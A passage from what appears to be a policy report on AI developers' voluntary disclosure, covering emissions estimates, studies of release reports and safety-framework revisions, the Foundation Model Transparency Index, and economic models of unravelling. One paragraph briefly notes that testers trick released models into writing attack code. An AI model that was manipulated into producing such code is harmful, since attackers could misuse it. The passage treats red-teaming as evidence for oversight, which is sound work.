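### Estimates, reverse-engineering and leaks

A sceptic could reply that outsiders don't need the records if they can learn enough about their contents by estimating, reverse-engineering the model or waiting for leaks.

Estimates of energy use are often close enough. Wang and colleagues checked their method on 292 models whose developers had published emissions. Excluding the most extreme tenth of errors, 74% of their estimates were within a factor of two of the published figure and 82% were within a factor of three. Epoch AI estimates in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* that a typical query uses about 0.3 watt-hours, close to the median of 0.24 that Google reports for text prompts to its Gemini app.

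Estimates this accurate are good enough to judge whether AI training matters to a country's total emissions, but not to tell which of two rival models is cleaner or whether a company cut its emissions by a third. Wang and colleagues could measure their error only because some developers had published figures. They studied only open models, so nobody knows whether the method works as well for closed ones.

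Poor data can also make a developer look worse than it is. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* describes an outside estimate of training emissions that fell 88-fold once researchers used Google's own data on its chips, data centres and electricity. Outsiders' benchmarks also overstate the energy needed to answer queries by 4 to 20 times, because they miss companies' efficiency gains at scale. The Vietnamese VTC News report *Chatbot AI nào phát thải lớn nhất?* gives an estimate of 1.92 g of CO2 for an ordinary conversation with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, assuming that US gas plants supply the power. With electricity that emits 20 g of CO2 per kWh, the same conversation would emit about 0.06 g.

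Company-wide figures are of limited help because they don't give the energy use of particular models. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs took only 10–23% of research computing spending at three major AI companies. This supports their finding about hidden development work, but it can't be broken down by model. In November 2026 a California law began requiring large companies to report their company-wide emissions, including those from the electricity they use. OpenAI and Anthropic had published no carbon reports before then, according to Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026). OpenAI also promised that month to avoid non-disclosure agreements in data-centre deals and to provide clear data on energy and water use (Bass, *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*, 2026),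 but those data would cover sites rather than models.

Reverse-engineering works well when one example is enough. Testers who trick a released model into writing attack code have shown that it can do so, without needing a helpful-only version. Researchers can also work out some details of a model's architecture by analysing the probabilities it returns. But if testers fail to trick a model, a more skilled attacker may still succeed. Reverse-engineering is therefore a poor source of evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which an official needs when deciding whether the model is safe enough.

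Leaks can expose what no test would show, but officials can't rely on one arriving in time. An employee who leaks may lose their career, and may release one alarming memo rather than the full list of tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends legal protection for whistleblowers alongside outside evaluation and public information-sharing. Unreported tests and secret in-house models may leave no trace in the products that outsiders can examine, so a leak may be the only alternative to the developer's own records.

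## What developers report when no law requires it

Claim 3 was that developers release too little of what they know when no law requires disclosure. Several teams have checked part of this claim by reading what companies publish. Their evidence is fairly strong for social effects such as bias, energy use and labour, but thinner for the catastrophic risks that concern regulators most.

### Social effects in 186 release reports

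Reuel and colleagues gathered the documents that more than 50 developers issued with their models between 2018 and the autumn of 2025. They counted everything a developer published at a launch, such as a technical report, system card and blog post, as one report, for a total of 186. They also collected 248 sources that appeared after release. Outsiders alone wrote 211 of these, and developers wrote 17 about their own models. In the other 20, developers tested their own models alongside competitors'.

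Volunteers with backgrounds in AI research then scored each source from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on each of the seven social effects. On bias, for instance, a developer got 0 for not mentioning it and 1 for only stating that it checks for bias. It got 2 for giving a result, such as a benchmark score, without properly explaining the method, and 3 for explaining the method well enough for readers to understand the result. On energy use and financial cost, a developer could get 1 just by naming its chips or the training time, because an outsider could use these to estimate both. When two volunteers independently scored the same item, their scores matched 85% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time.

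First-party results averaged 0.77 and third-party results averaged 2.64. The first-party average apparently includes results that developers published some time after release, which tended to be fuller. The 186 release reports alone average 0.56, calculated from the study's quarterly figures. The table breaks this down by subject, and its last two columns also come from the quarterly figures.

| Subject | Reports with no information | Average score, all reports | Average score, leaving out reports with no information |
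|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 67% | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| Energy and emissions | 59% | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0.12 | 1.5 |

Only 15 reports, or 8.06%, contained anything about the people who label data and moderate content.

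How much a gap in developers' reporting matters depends on whether anyone else fills it. Two thirds of developers' reports had nothing on bias, but the researchers scored 465 third-party results on it. They found no third-party results on labour.

### Comparing developers with outsiders

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 makes developers look worse than they are, because the two groups entered the data in different ways. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for each subject in turn, so a paper on bias doesn't get a zero for ignoring electricity use. A developer's release report gets a score on all seven subjects, including zeros for those it leaves out. The researchers also kept only peer-reviewed papers from their literature searches, and reviewers normally expect authors to explain their methods.

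Scoring 186 reports on seven subjects gives 1,302 scores, of which 873 are zeros. Excluding the zeros raises the developers' average at release from 0.56 to about 1.7. By this estimate, missing information accounts for a little over half of the gap between release reports and outsiders' work, and the rest comes from developers giving less detail in what they did publish.

In their breakdown by company, Reuel and colleagues even out the comparison the other way, by giving outsiders a zero for each subject on which they published nothing about a company's models. Outsiders then average 2.11 on Google's models, compared with 1.30 for Google itself. The corresponding averages are 1.66 and 0.51 for Anthropic, and 0.43 and 0.29 for AI21 Labs, a small Israeli developer. Outsiders still provide more detail than the developers, but neither provides much about a little-known company.

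The researchers also ran a regression that controlled for the year, the country, the type of organisation and whether the model was open. On six of the seven subjects, first-party results had about 9 to 100 times lower odds of a higher score. But this doesn't solve the problem, because the regression uses the same scores, including the zeros.

The scores also measure how much detail developers disclose, not how good their tests are. A developer can score 3 by fully documenting a badly designed bias test, while one that runs an excellent test but doesn't publish the result scores 0. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how carefully companies test their models. But claim 3 is about what companies release, and the zeros are the most useful data for assessing that.

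### Has reporting declined?

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers now report less than they used to, particularly on environmental costs and bias. Averaging their quarterly figures by year, weighted by the number of releases, gives:

| Year | Release reports | Energy and emissions | Bias | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
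| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

The researchers say environmental reporting fell after the third quarter of 2023. In the raw averages, though, most of the decline had already happened by then, and the score held steady through 2024 before dropping again.

Averages like these can fall even if no company changes its habits. Releases more than quadrupled from 2022 to 2024, and many came from new companies that had never reported much. Comparing a company with its own past is a better test. Meta reported its bias and harm tests in detail for three early language models, OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned such tests only vaguely for its most recent release. The researchers see similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Developers they interviewed said that bias was not currently a priority and that the environment had become a touchy subject.

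In the third quarter of 2025, the latest in the data, the average across all subjects instead rose to 0.66, from 0.28 in the second quarter, and the bias score rose from 0.32 to 1.09. The third quarter had only 11 releases, so one or two thorough reports could account for much of the rise. Over the same period, the energy score fell from 0.27 to 0.18, and the labour score stayed at zero.

Some information also arrives late, after many customers have already chosen a model. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published its own fairness results a year and a half later. Environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large came about six months to a year and a half after release.

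Researchers may also miss information if they read only model cards. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) examined 26 models that can write code, from ten publishers, on 20 criteria such as privacy, licensing, wages and energy use. A language model answered five yes-or-no questions about each document and criterion, and the researchers compared a sample of 230 of its assessments with human ones. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 based on the model cards alone, and 2.82 when the researchers followed the cards' references to technical papers and other documents. For example, one automated tool listed the energy use of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 as missing, although the model's technical paper gave it as 131 megawatt-hours for the initial training.

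Following the references also changed the trend. Among large changes between consecutive releases, the model cards alone showed 14 declines and 7 improvements, while the fuller set of documents showed 7 declines and 16 improvements. Reuel and colleagues are less likely to have made this error because they combined all the documents from each launch and followed explicit references to earlier ones. But the result is a reason to be cautious about any claim of decline that rests on a single type of document.

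The finding on labour held up better. Even with all the documents, criteria for wages, working conditions and legal employment scored among the lowest, and there was no evidence on them for most models. Since most of these 26 models are open and come with technical papers, the most secretive companies would probably do worse.

### Promises about catastrophic risk

Reuel and colleagues studied only social effects, so their results provide little evidence about how companies report on biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The closest equivalent for those dangers is research on companies' safety frameworks. Twelve companies published frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit.

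*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria covering how they identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

These percentages depend heavily on the criteria used. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit, and based their criteria on a risk-management model whose lead author is one of them. They concede that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. They scored whether the text contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or whether the company kept it. A company may do more or less than it promises in writing.

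Another of the paper's figures depends less on the scoring standard. It combines the highest scores that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion, giving the score of an imaginary company that had adopted all of its competitors' best practices. That company would score 54%, so the median company had committed to about a third of what its competitors, taken together, had already agreed to. The gap was widest for governance, where the combined best practices scored 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

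Vague wording is a problem even where a framework covers a subject. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. If a company promises only to consider a pause, no outsider can show that it broke its word by carrying on. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Even an outsider who knows a company's test results may therefore be unable to tell whether those results should have triggered action.

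### Changes that developers did not announce

Companies revise their frameworks, and a reader who relies on a company's summary of a revision may miss what changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every retrievable public version of the twelve frameworks, along with the companies' changelogs and announcements. Seven companies had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments across them.

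A change counted as material if it affected, for example, what a commitment covered, the threshold that triggered it, how binding it was or what followed from a test result. Changing "will" to "may" would qualify. Zhu then checked whether someone could learn about each change from the company's own account alone. The account identified some changes and their direction. For others, it mentioned only the general subject, for instance by stating that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive without listing which ones. It left some out entirely. The strict measure counted a change as silent unless the account fully identified it, while the lenient measure counted only the changes left out entirely.

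| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict measure | Silent, lenient measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
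| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | no account published | no account published |

For the eight framework revisions that came with an account of the changes, the accounts omitted 64% of the 392 material changes by the strict measure and 30% by the lenient one. The strict figure drops to 49% if we count whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, because companies tend to describe changes by theme.

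Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that accelerates AI research originally gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The revised version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had committed to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. The next version of its policy kept only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change.

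Of the commitments that companies altered or dropped, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That figure excludes the 173 commitments that companies added, a third of them in Meta's latest revision. With these included, weakened and dropped commitments make up just under half of all material changes. By the strict measure, companies made 70% of weakening changes silently, compared with 52% of strengthening changes. Zhu doesn't infer that companies meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may be keener to describe what they have added.

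These results need some caution because language models did much of the coding. Claude, Anthropic's model, assisted with the first round, and Zhu reviewed about a third of the codes individually. Other runs and versions of Claude then served as independent coders. They agreed well on whether a change was material, but much less on whether a company had announced it fully or only partly. On a sample of 50 items, two other Claude models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from the final codes. Zhu names the lack of an independent human coder as the study's most important limitation. Anthropic is also one of the companies under study, although its rates don't look unusually favorable.

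Silent revision also differs from secrecy, because in most cases both versions of a framework are public and a patient reader can compare them, as Zhu did. The study therefore shows that companies leave readers to find important changes themselves, but it doesn't measure how many internal test results they withhold. The sample isn't purely voluntary either, since five of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes were made after California's framework law took effect in January 2026.

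The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded AI companies in its AI Safety Index of July 2026. Its reviewers gave no company a grade above C+ and accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

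Researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. It measures what companies disclose about a much wider range of subjects than the promises in their safety frameworks. The latest edition is from December 2025, and Stanford's AI Index was still using its scores in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

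*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how many of 100 items they disclosed about their flagship model, such as the sources of its training data, its energy use or its risk tests. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. Scores averaged 40.69 and ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and altered the rest, often to make them stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of several of its model's abilities. It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to improve.

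Companies also cooperated less in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted submitted a report on their own practices, down from 74% in 2024. For Anthropic, Mistral and four others, the researchers had to search for public information. This may have lowered those companies' scores, because companies that submit reports sometimes disclose information they had never published. Much of the rise in the average score from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 came from such disclosures.

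Mistral's fall of 37 points is therefore weak evidence of a real decline, since it submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's fall of 29 points is better evidence, because it submitted reports both times. Amazon also submitted both times and fell by only 2 points, while IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained points under the same stricter rules. More direct evidence of withdrawal comes from AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024 but disclosed none of these in 2025.

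The index also provides the best evidence that developers publish a good deal without being required to, since most companies disclosed evaluations of their flagship models' abilities and risks. Large developers issued long system cards before any law on frontier models required them, as OpenAI did for o1 in 2024. Anthropic has gone further with its safety framework than the law requires. It published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of the seven revisions Zhu considered, though not for the largest. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions in full and found that the redline showed all five material changes, two of which readers could not have fully identified from Anthropic's written summaries.

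Outsiders have trouble checking the results that companies publish. An evaluation counted as reproducible only if it came with its code and the prompts given to the model, and companies often provided too little. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. If the test questions and answers were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect only memorization.

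Companies disclosed least about how they built their models. The median company disclosed only 6 of 34 items on data, computing power and other inputs. Six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size, components and architecture. A company could also earn a point for stating that it lacked a piece of information and naming who held it, so one whose cloud provider would not share energy figures could score without reporting any.

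### Differences between companies

Companies facing much the same laws publish very different amounts. IBM disclosed six items that no other company in the index did, which shows that a company can publish such information and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and its models don't compete with the most powerful ones. The top three companies in the index all sell mainly to businesses. The index also covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five scored in the middle.

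Companies that publish their model weights may still disclose little else. The five companies in the index with open-weight models scored higher on average than the others, but DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba only 26.

A company may disclose a lot about one subject and little or nothing about another. Anthropic had the highest-scoring safety framework in Stelling and colleagues' study, but Reuel and colleagues gave its nine release reports an average of zero on energy and emissions. Meta averaged 2.75 out of 3 on that subject and zero on labour. Google's overall average of 1.30 was the highest among large developers in Reuel's study, yet its DeepMind unit left three quarters of the material changes in one framework revision unannounced, on Zhu's strict measure.

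xAI is more consistent. Its three release reports scored zero on all seven social effects, and it published no account of any of its four framework revisions. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or the steps they take to reduce those risks. For companies like these, a regulator that relied on voluntary reports would have almost nothing to work with.

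## Why developers disclose or withhold results

Release reports show what a developer left out but rarely explain why. To find out, Reuel and colleagues held 45- to 90-minute interviews in September 2025 with ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. All had worked directly on building models, evaluating them or governing the organisation. One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

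That remark is about running tests, which is a separate decision from publishing the results. A law that only required companies to publish their results would not make them run more tests.

Ten interviews can suggest explanations but can't show how common each one is. Reuel and colleagues say their sample doesn't represent smaller organisations or poorer countries, and that few people outside Europe and North America replied. The interviewees were anonymous, so readers can't compare their accounts with what their employers published. People explaining their own industry's gaps may also prefer reasons that don't blame their employers, such as a lack of good tests.

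### Compliance, adoption and reputation

The interviewees described conflicting motives. One from a company said that developers run evaluations because regulations require them, and because knowing the risks lets a company decide which ones to accept. But the law can also discourage disclosure. Reuel and colleagues found that reporting was weakest where a bad result could bring legal or reputational trouble, and they suggest "safe harbours", rules that protect developers who report in good faith. They also note that few developers fill in the standard forms researchers designed for describing training data, probably because some fear revealing that they used data unlawfully.

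Companies publish results that they expect to win customers. This may explain why the three highest scorers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index all sell mainly to businesses. A bank's purchasing department can send vendors a long questionnaire and reject those that don't answer, which someone choosing a chatbot for homework won't do.

Concern for reputation affects what companies test. One interviewee said that businesses focus on toxic output because it is part of their normal risk management, while bias and unequal performance seem less likely to embarrass them. A slightly higher error rate for speakers of one dialect is harder to publicize than a screenshot of a chatbot praising a dictator. Sensitive content was the subject that developers covered most often in the release reports.

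The same concern can stop a company from publishing what it knows. One company interviewee said firms leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. Another said their company plays down its work on bias in the current political climate.

### Unwilling or unable

Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps on privacy and labour to a lack of methods. They attribute the decline in environmental reporting to low priority, since companies that once published energy figures knew how to produce them. One interviewee called designing new evaluation methods "incredibly time consuming", and another said their organisation lacked the research staff. A law can more easily make unwilling companies use existing methods than make up for a lack of methods.

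The explanation is less convincing for labour. The psychological harm that content moderators suffer is difficult to measure, but a company can publish how many people labelled its data, in which countries and for what hourly pay without a new scientific method. If a contractor employs the labellers, the developer can require these figures in the contract. The explanation is also doubtful for bias. One interviewee said that bias depends so much on context that no evaluations exist for it, but outsiders have published hundreds of bias results on these same models. Developers may reasonably doubt that any of those tests suits their product, but that is a better reason to explain a result carefully than to publish nothing.

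### How buyers' suspicion could replace a law

Economists have a well-known argument that companies will disclose without being forced to. It builds on a problem George Akerlof described in 1970 as a "market for lemons", or bad used cars. If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they pay the same for both, which drives out sellers of good products. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed how disclosure can solve this problem (Duke University lecture slides, 2025).

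Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more when the customer buys more. The salesman may withhold facts or describe them vaguely, but can't say anything false, perhaps because the customer can check. A sensible customer assumes that the salesman would have mentioned anything good, and so treats silence as bad news. Milgrom calls this "extreme skepticism" and proves that the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant.

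Suppose, for example, that each developer's model has a quality between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If nobody publishes test results, buyers expect a quality of 0.5 and pay that for every model. A developer whose model has a quality of 0.9 can then raise its price from 0.5 to 0.9 by publishing its results, and every other developer with a model above 0.5 also gains by publishing.

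Buyers now know that the silent developers are all between 0 and 0.5, so they pay those developers only 0.25. Everyone above 0.25 then has a reason to publish, which lowers the price paid to those still silent to 0.125, and so on. After ten rounds that price is below 0.001. Economists call this process unravelling, and it stops only when every developer except the worst has published.

Dranove and Jin's research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010) explains that where unravelling works, a government mandate costs money and achieves nothing. Applied to AI, the argument implies that customers can already infer what they need to know from xAI's silence about its models' risks.

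The argument depends on strict conditions. Milgrom's proof assumes that communication is free and that buyers can detect any withholding, so they can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can't verify that statement from an AI developer because they have no complete list of the tests it ran. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions in all, including that quality has a single dimension, sellers know their own quality, buyers interpret silence correctly, and buyers will pay for any improvement.

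### When publishing has a cost

Economists have worked out what happens when some of these conditions fail. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, present a model based on work by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in the early 1980s, in which every seller who discloses pays a fixed cost.

In the example above, let T be the quality of a developer for whom publishing and silence are equally profitable. If this developer publishes, it gets T − c. If it stays silent, buyers place it among the developers between 0 and T, whose average quality is T/2, and pay T/2. Setting the two equal gives:

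T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

If publishing costs 0.2, every developer with a quality below 0.4 stays silent. That is 40% of developers, and each sells its model for 0.2. A developer with a quality of 0.39 would receive only 0.19 after costs if it published, so it earns more by staying silent. If the cost is 0.5 or more, no developer publishes.

For an AI developer, the cost of disclosure (c) includes the work of preparing the results and the value of the information to rivals. Smith distinguishes good news that discourages competitors from good news that helps them. A company that announces a lead in some capability may discourage rivals, but if it explains how it filtered its data or organised its training, rivals can copy its methods. Consistent with this, companies in the Transparency Index disclosed least about data, computing power and other inputs.

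Smith's model assumes that disclosure costs every firm the same amount, a common criticism according to the slides. Disclosure probably costs some AI developers much more than others. A company that trained its model on pirated books risks a lawsuit if it lists its sources, a risk that a company with fully licensed data doesn't face. The companies with the most damaging information may therefore have the strongest reasons to withhold it, even if buyers punish them for doing so.

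The model also supports an argument against a mandate. Dranove and Jin report Jovanovic's result that compulsory disclosure is excessive if cost is the only reason for silence. In the example, the silent 40% have an average quality of 0.2, and buyers already pay 0.2 for their models. If a law required these developers to publish, buyers would pay some of them more and others less, but the total would stay the same. Each developer would spend 0.2 on disclosure for no overall gain.

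This result assumes that the information only changes prices. If a hospital used it to avoid a dangerous product, or an official used it to order better safeguards, the gain could exceed the cost. Smith adds that when disclosure is costly because rivals learn from it, society may benefit from what they learn.

### When buyers don't know who has tested

Silence is harder to interpret if a company may have nothing to report. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines why managers withhold information even when publishing it wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. According to Smith, the model assumes that some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), which develops the same idea, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has no information or is withholding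 bad news, so only some managers disclose.

Suppose that publishing is free but buyers know that only half of developers have tested their models. Again, let T be the quality at which a developer that has tested is indifferent between publishing and silence. The silent developers fall into two groups:

- Developers that haven't tested make up 0.5 of the market, with an average quality of 0.5.
- Developers that tested and got a result below T make up 0.5 × T of the market, with an average quality of T/2.

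Buyers pay the average quality of everyone who is silent, and at the threshold this price must equal T:

(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5T × T/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5T) = T

Multiplying out and simplifying gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

Developers that test their models and score below 0.41 stay silent. About 29% of all developers publish a result, and more than a quarter of the other 71% are hiding a bad one. A developer that finds a quality of 0.05 sells its model for 0.41, about eight times what it is worth, because buyers can't distinguish that developer from one that never tested.

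Even a little uncertainty about whether developers have tested lets those with the worst results withhold them. If a share p of developers hasn't tested, the same calculation gives a threshold of √p ÷ (1 + √p). With 10% untested, developers that scored below 0.24 stay silent, and with 1% untested, those below 0.09 still do. This might not matter much for ordinary products, but when tests measure whether a model can help build weapons, officials most need to see the worst few results.

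The interviews suggest that it is hard to tell what a developer's silence about social effects means. If companies test for bias or privacy problems only when the business or the law requires it, silence often means that nobody looked. Large developers are known to test for dangerous abilities, so their silence about a whole subject, such as biological weapons, would be more suspicious. But a company can still leave out one study without appearing silent on the subject.

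Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies with safety frameworks commits to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. If a company can stop an evaluator from publishing, readers who see no outside report can't tell whether an evaluator found something bad or no evaluator tested the model.

According to this model, a law that only required developers to state truthfully which tests they had run could have a large effect. Buyers could identify developers who were hiding results, and their suspicion would push those developers to disclose. Some developers might respond by testing less. The law also wouldn't reduce the cost of publishing or influence buyers who don't care what the tests found.

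Companies have reasons to avoid promising to disclose results, even voluntarily. Dranove and Jin describe a 2007 argument by Grubb that a seller with good results today may be unwilling to publish them if it would then have to publish worse results later. Similarly, an AI developer whose latest model did well on safety tests may refuse to promise to report the same tests, in the same detail, for the next one.

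### Buyers who don't read silence as bad news

Unravelling also fails if buyers aren't suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple game in which some players had private information and chose whether to reveal it to others. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. If buyers in the example above treated a silent developer as average, every developer below 0.5 would stay silent and get paid 0.5.

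Dranove and Jin describe similar failures in real markets. Before a US law required nutrition labels, many producers of fatty salad dressings didn't state the fat content, although they could have done so cheaply and credibly. After the law took effect, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales, so buyers evidently hadn't guessed how fatty they were. Only about half of US health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, voluntarily published quality ratings. Some of the others had already collected the data and sent it to the rating body with instructions not to publish it under their names, so cost can't have been their main reason for withholding it.

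Experiments with AI products have had mixed results. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants made decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, over ten rounds per task. In each round they could delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Some participants knew nothing about individual systems. Others saw each system's accuracy, and one group also saw the quality of its data, which indicated how well it would work on new cases.

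Participants who didn't know how accurate the systems were delegated too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were. Those who knew chose better systems, and the improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad ones, but they didn't delegate more often overall. If real customers behave the same way, a developer that publishes good results can win customers from its rivals, but total industry sales don't rise, so developers have little reason to organise disclosure together.

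Participants who saw both accuracy and data quality avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The experiment didn't let sellers choose what to reveal, so it is better evidence of how people use information than of how they interpret a company's silence.

Buyers may also have trouble absorbing what companies do publish. Milgrom considers a customer who can take in only a few of a salesman's facts, and shows that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A developer with 40 benchmark results and a launch page with room for six has the same incentive. Milgrom's customer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst reported one, and so isn't fooled. But a regulator wants to know how much worse the unreported results are, and the six published ones don't show that.

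Developers may also withhold results because they are already strong, or because they are unsure what their audience wants. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research showing that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. It also describes silence as safe for a company that doesn't know what its audience prefers. This could explain why a developer would play down its work on bias. Some customers would welcome a report on how the company reduced political or racial bias in its model, but others would see it as evidence that the company had imposed its politics. If buyers disagree about which results are good, no developer can gain by publishing first.

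### Harms that fall on other people

Most of these problems would shrink if buyers became more careful and publishing became cheaper. A more basic limit would remain, because buyers pay for what affects them. A company buying a coding assistant cares whether it writes working code, but it isn't affected by pollution from the developer's power plant or the treatment of the workers who label the training data, and it may not be harmed when a stranger uses the model to attack a water system.

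Suppose buyers pay only a fraction, w, of what a quality such as low emissions is worth to everyone. In the earlier calculation, a developer then earns wT − c by publishing and wT/2 by staying silent, so the threshold becomes T = 2c/w. The table gives the share of developers that stay silent.

| Fraction buyers pay for (w) | Publishing costs 0.05 | Publishing costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
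| 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 40% | everyone |
| 0.1 | everyone | everyone |

If buyers care about emissions only a tenth as much as they should, developers have no reason to make even a cheap disclosure. This is true even when buyers know that silent developers may have high emissions, because they won't pay more for low ones.

Reuel and colleagues found some evidence that the commercial motive affects disclosure. In their regression, universities and non-profits, which gain little by hiding energy use from customers, had more than four times companies' odds of scoring higher on reporting environmental costs. But this difference didn't extend to reporting in general. Non-profits and companies had the same average score, 0.56, across all seven social effects, and an interviewee suggested that non-profits can't afford to evaluate as widely as companies do.

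Anthropic, OpenAI and others publish long accounts of their models' dangerous abilities. The adoption motive alone doesn't explain this, because the victims of catastrophic misuse are mostly not customers. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' promises about sharing evaluation results, and the scores ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic, which scored highest, commits to giving summaries to the public and government bodies, among others. OpenAI scored 64% and promises to publish the factors behind major releases, but doesn't commit to alerting anyone if a model reaches its "Critical" level of capability. Google DeepMind scored 43%. It "aims" to tell governments about models that pose a material risk to public safety, and makes no commitment to publish evaluation results.

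Companies may publish these results to influence lawmakers, to reassure their own staff, or because they sincerely believe people should know. Some of the results are also good advertising. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking skills, it was both warning of a danger and describing a product that security teams would want. Evidence that safeguards fail appeals less to customers, so the theory predicts that companies will disclose more about what a model can do than about how easily attackers get past its safeguards.

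Developers benefit from advertising a dangerous ability only up to a point, because it also attracts regulators. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news about a firm makes another party more likely to take action that harms it. In some of the model's equilibria, firms disclose only moderate results. A developer might similarly publish a hacking score that impresses customers but withhold one that could lead a government to restrict the model.

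Officials could be suspicious of a developer's silence even though customers aren't. Milgrom intended the theory to cover regulators as well as customers, and the EU's compute threshold already works this way, because a company that stays silent keeps the extra duties. A regulator could extend this approach by assuming the worst about any risk that a developer doesn't report on, but only if a law let it impose duties based on that assumption. The approach therefore replaces a duty to disclose with a different legal power, so it isn't voluntary.

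### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 has tried voluntary disclosure on an international scale. It began the Hiroshima AI Process at its 2023 summit in Japan and later agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 it launched a reporting framework under which organisations explain how they follow the code. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the framework. It asks organisations 39 questions on subjects such as risk evaluation, security and governance, and publishes their answers.

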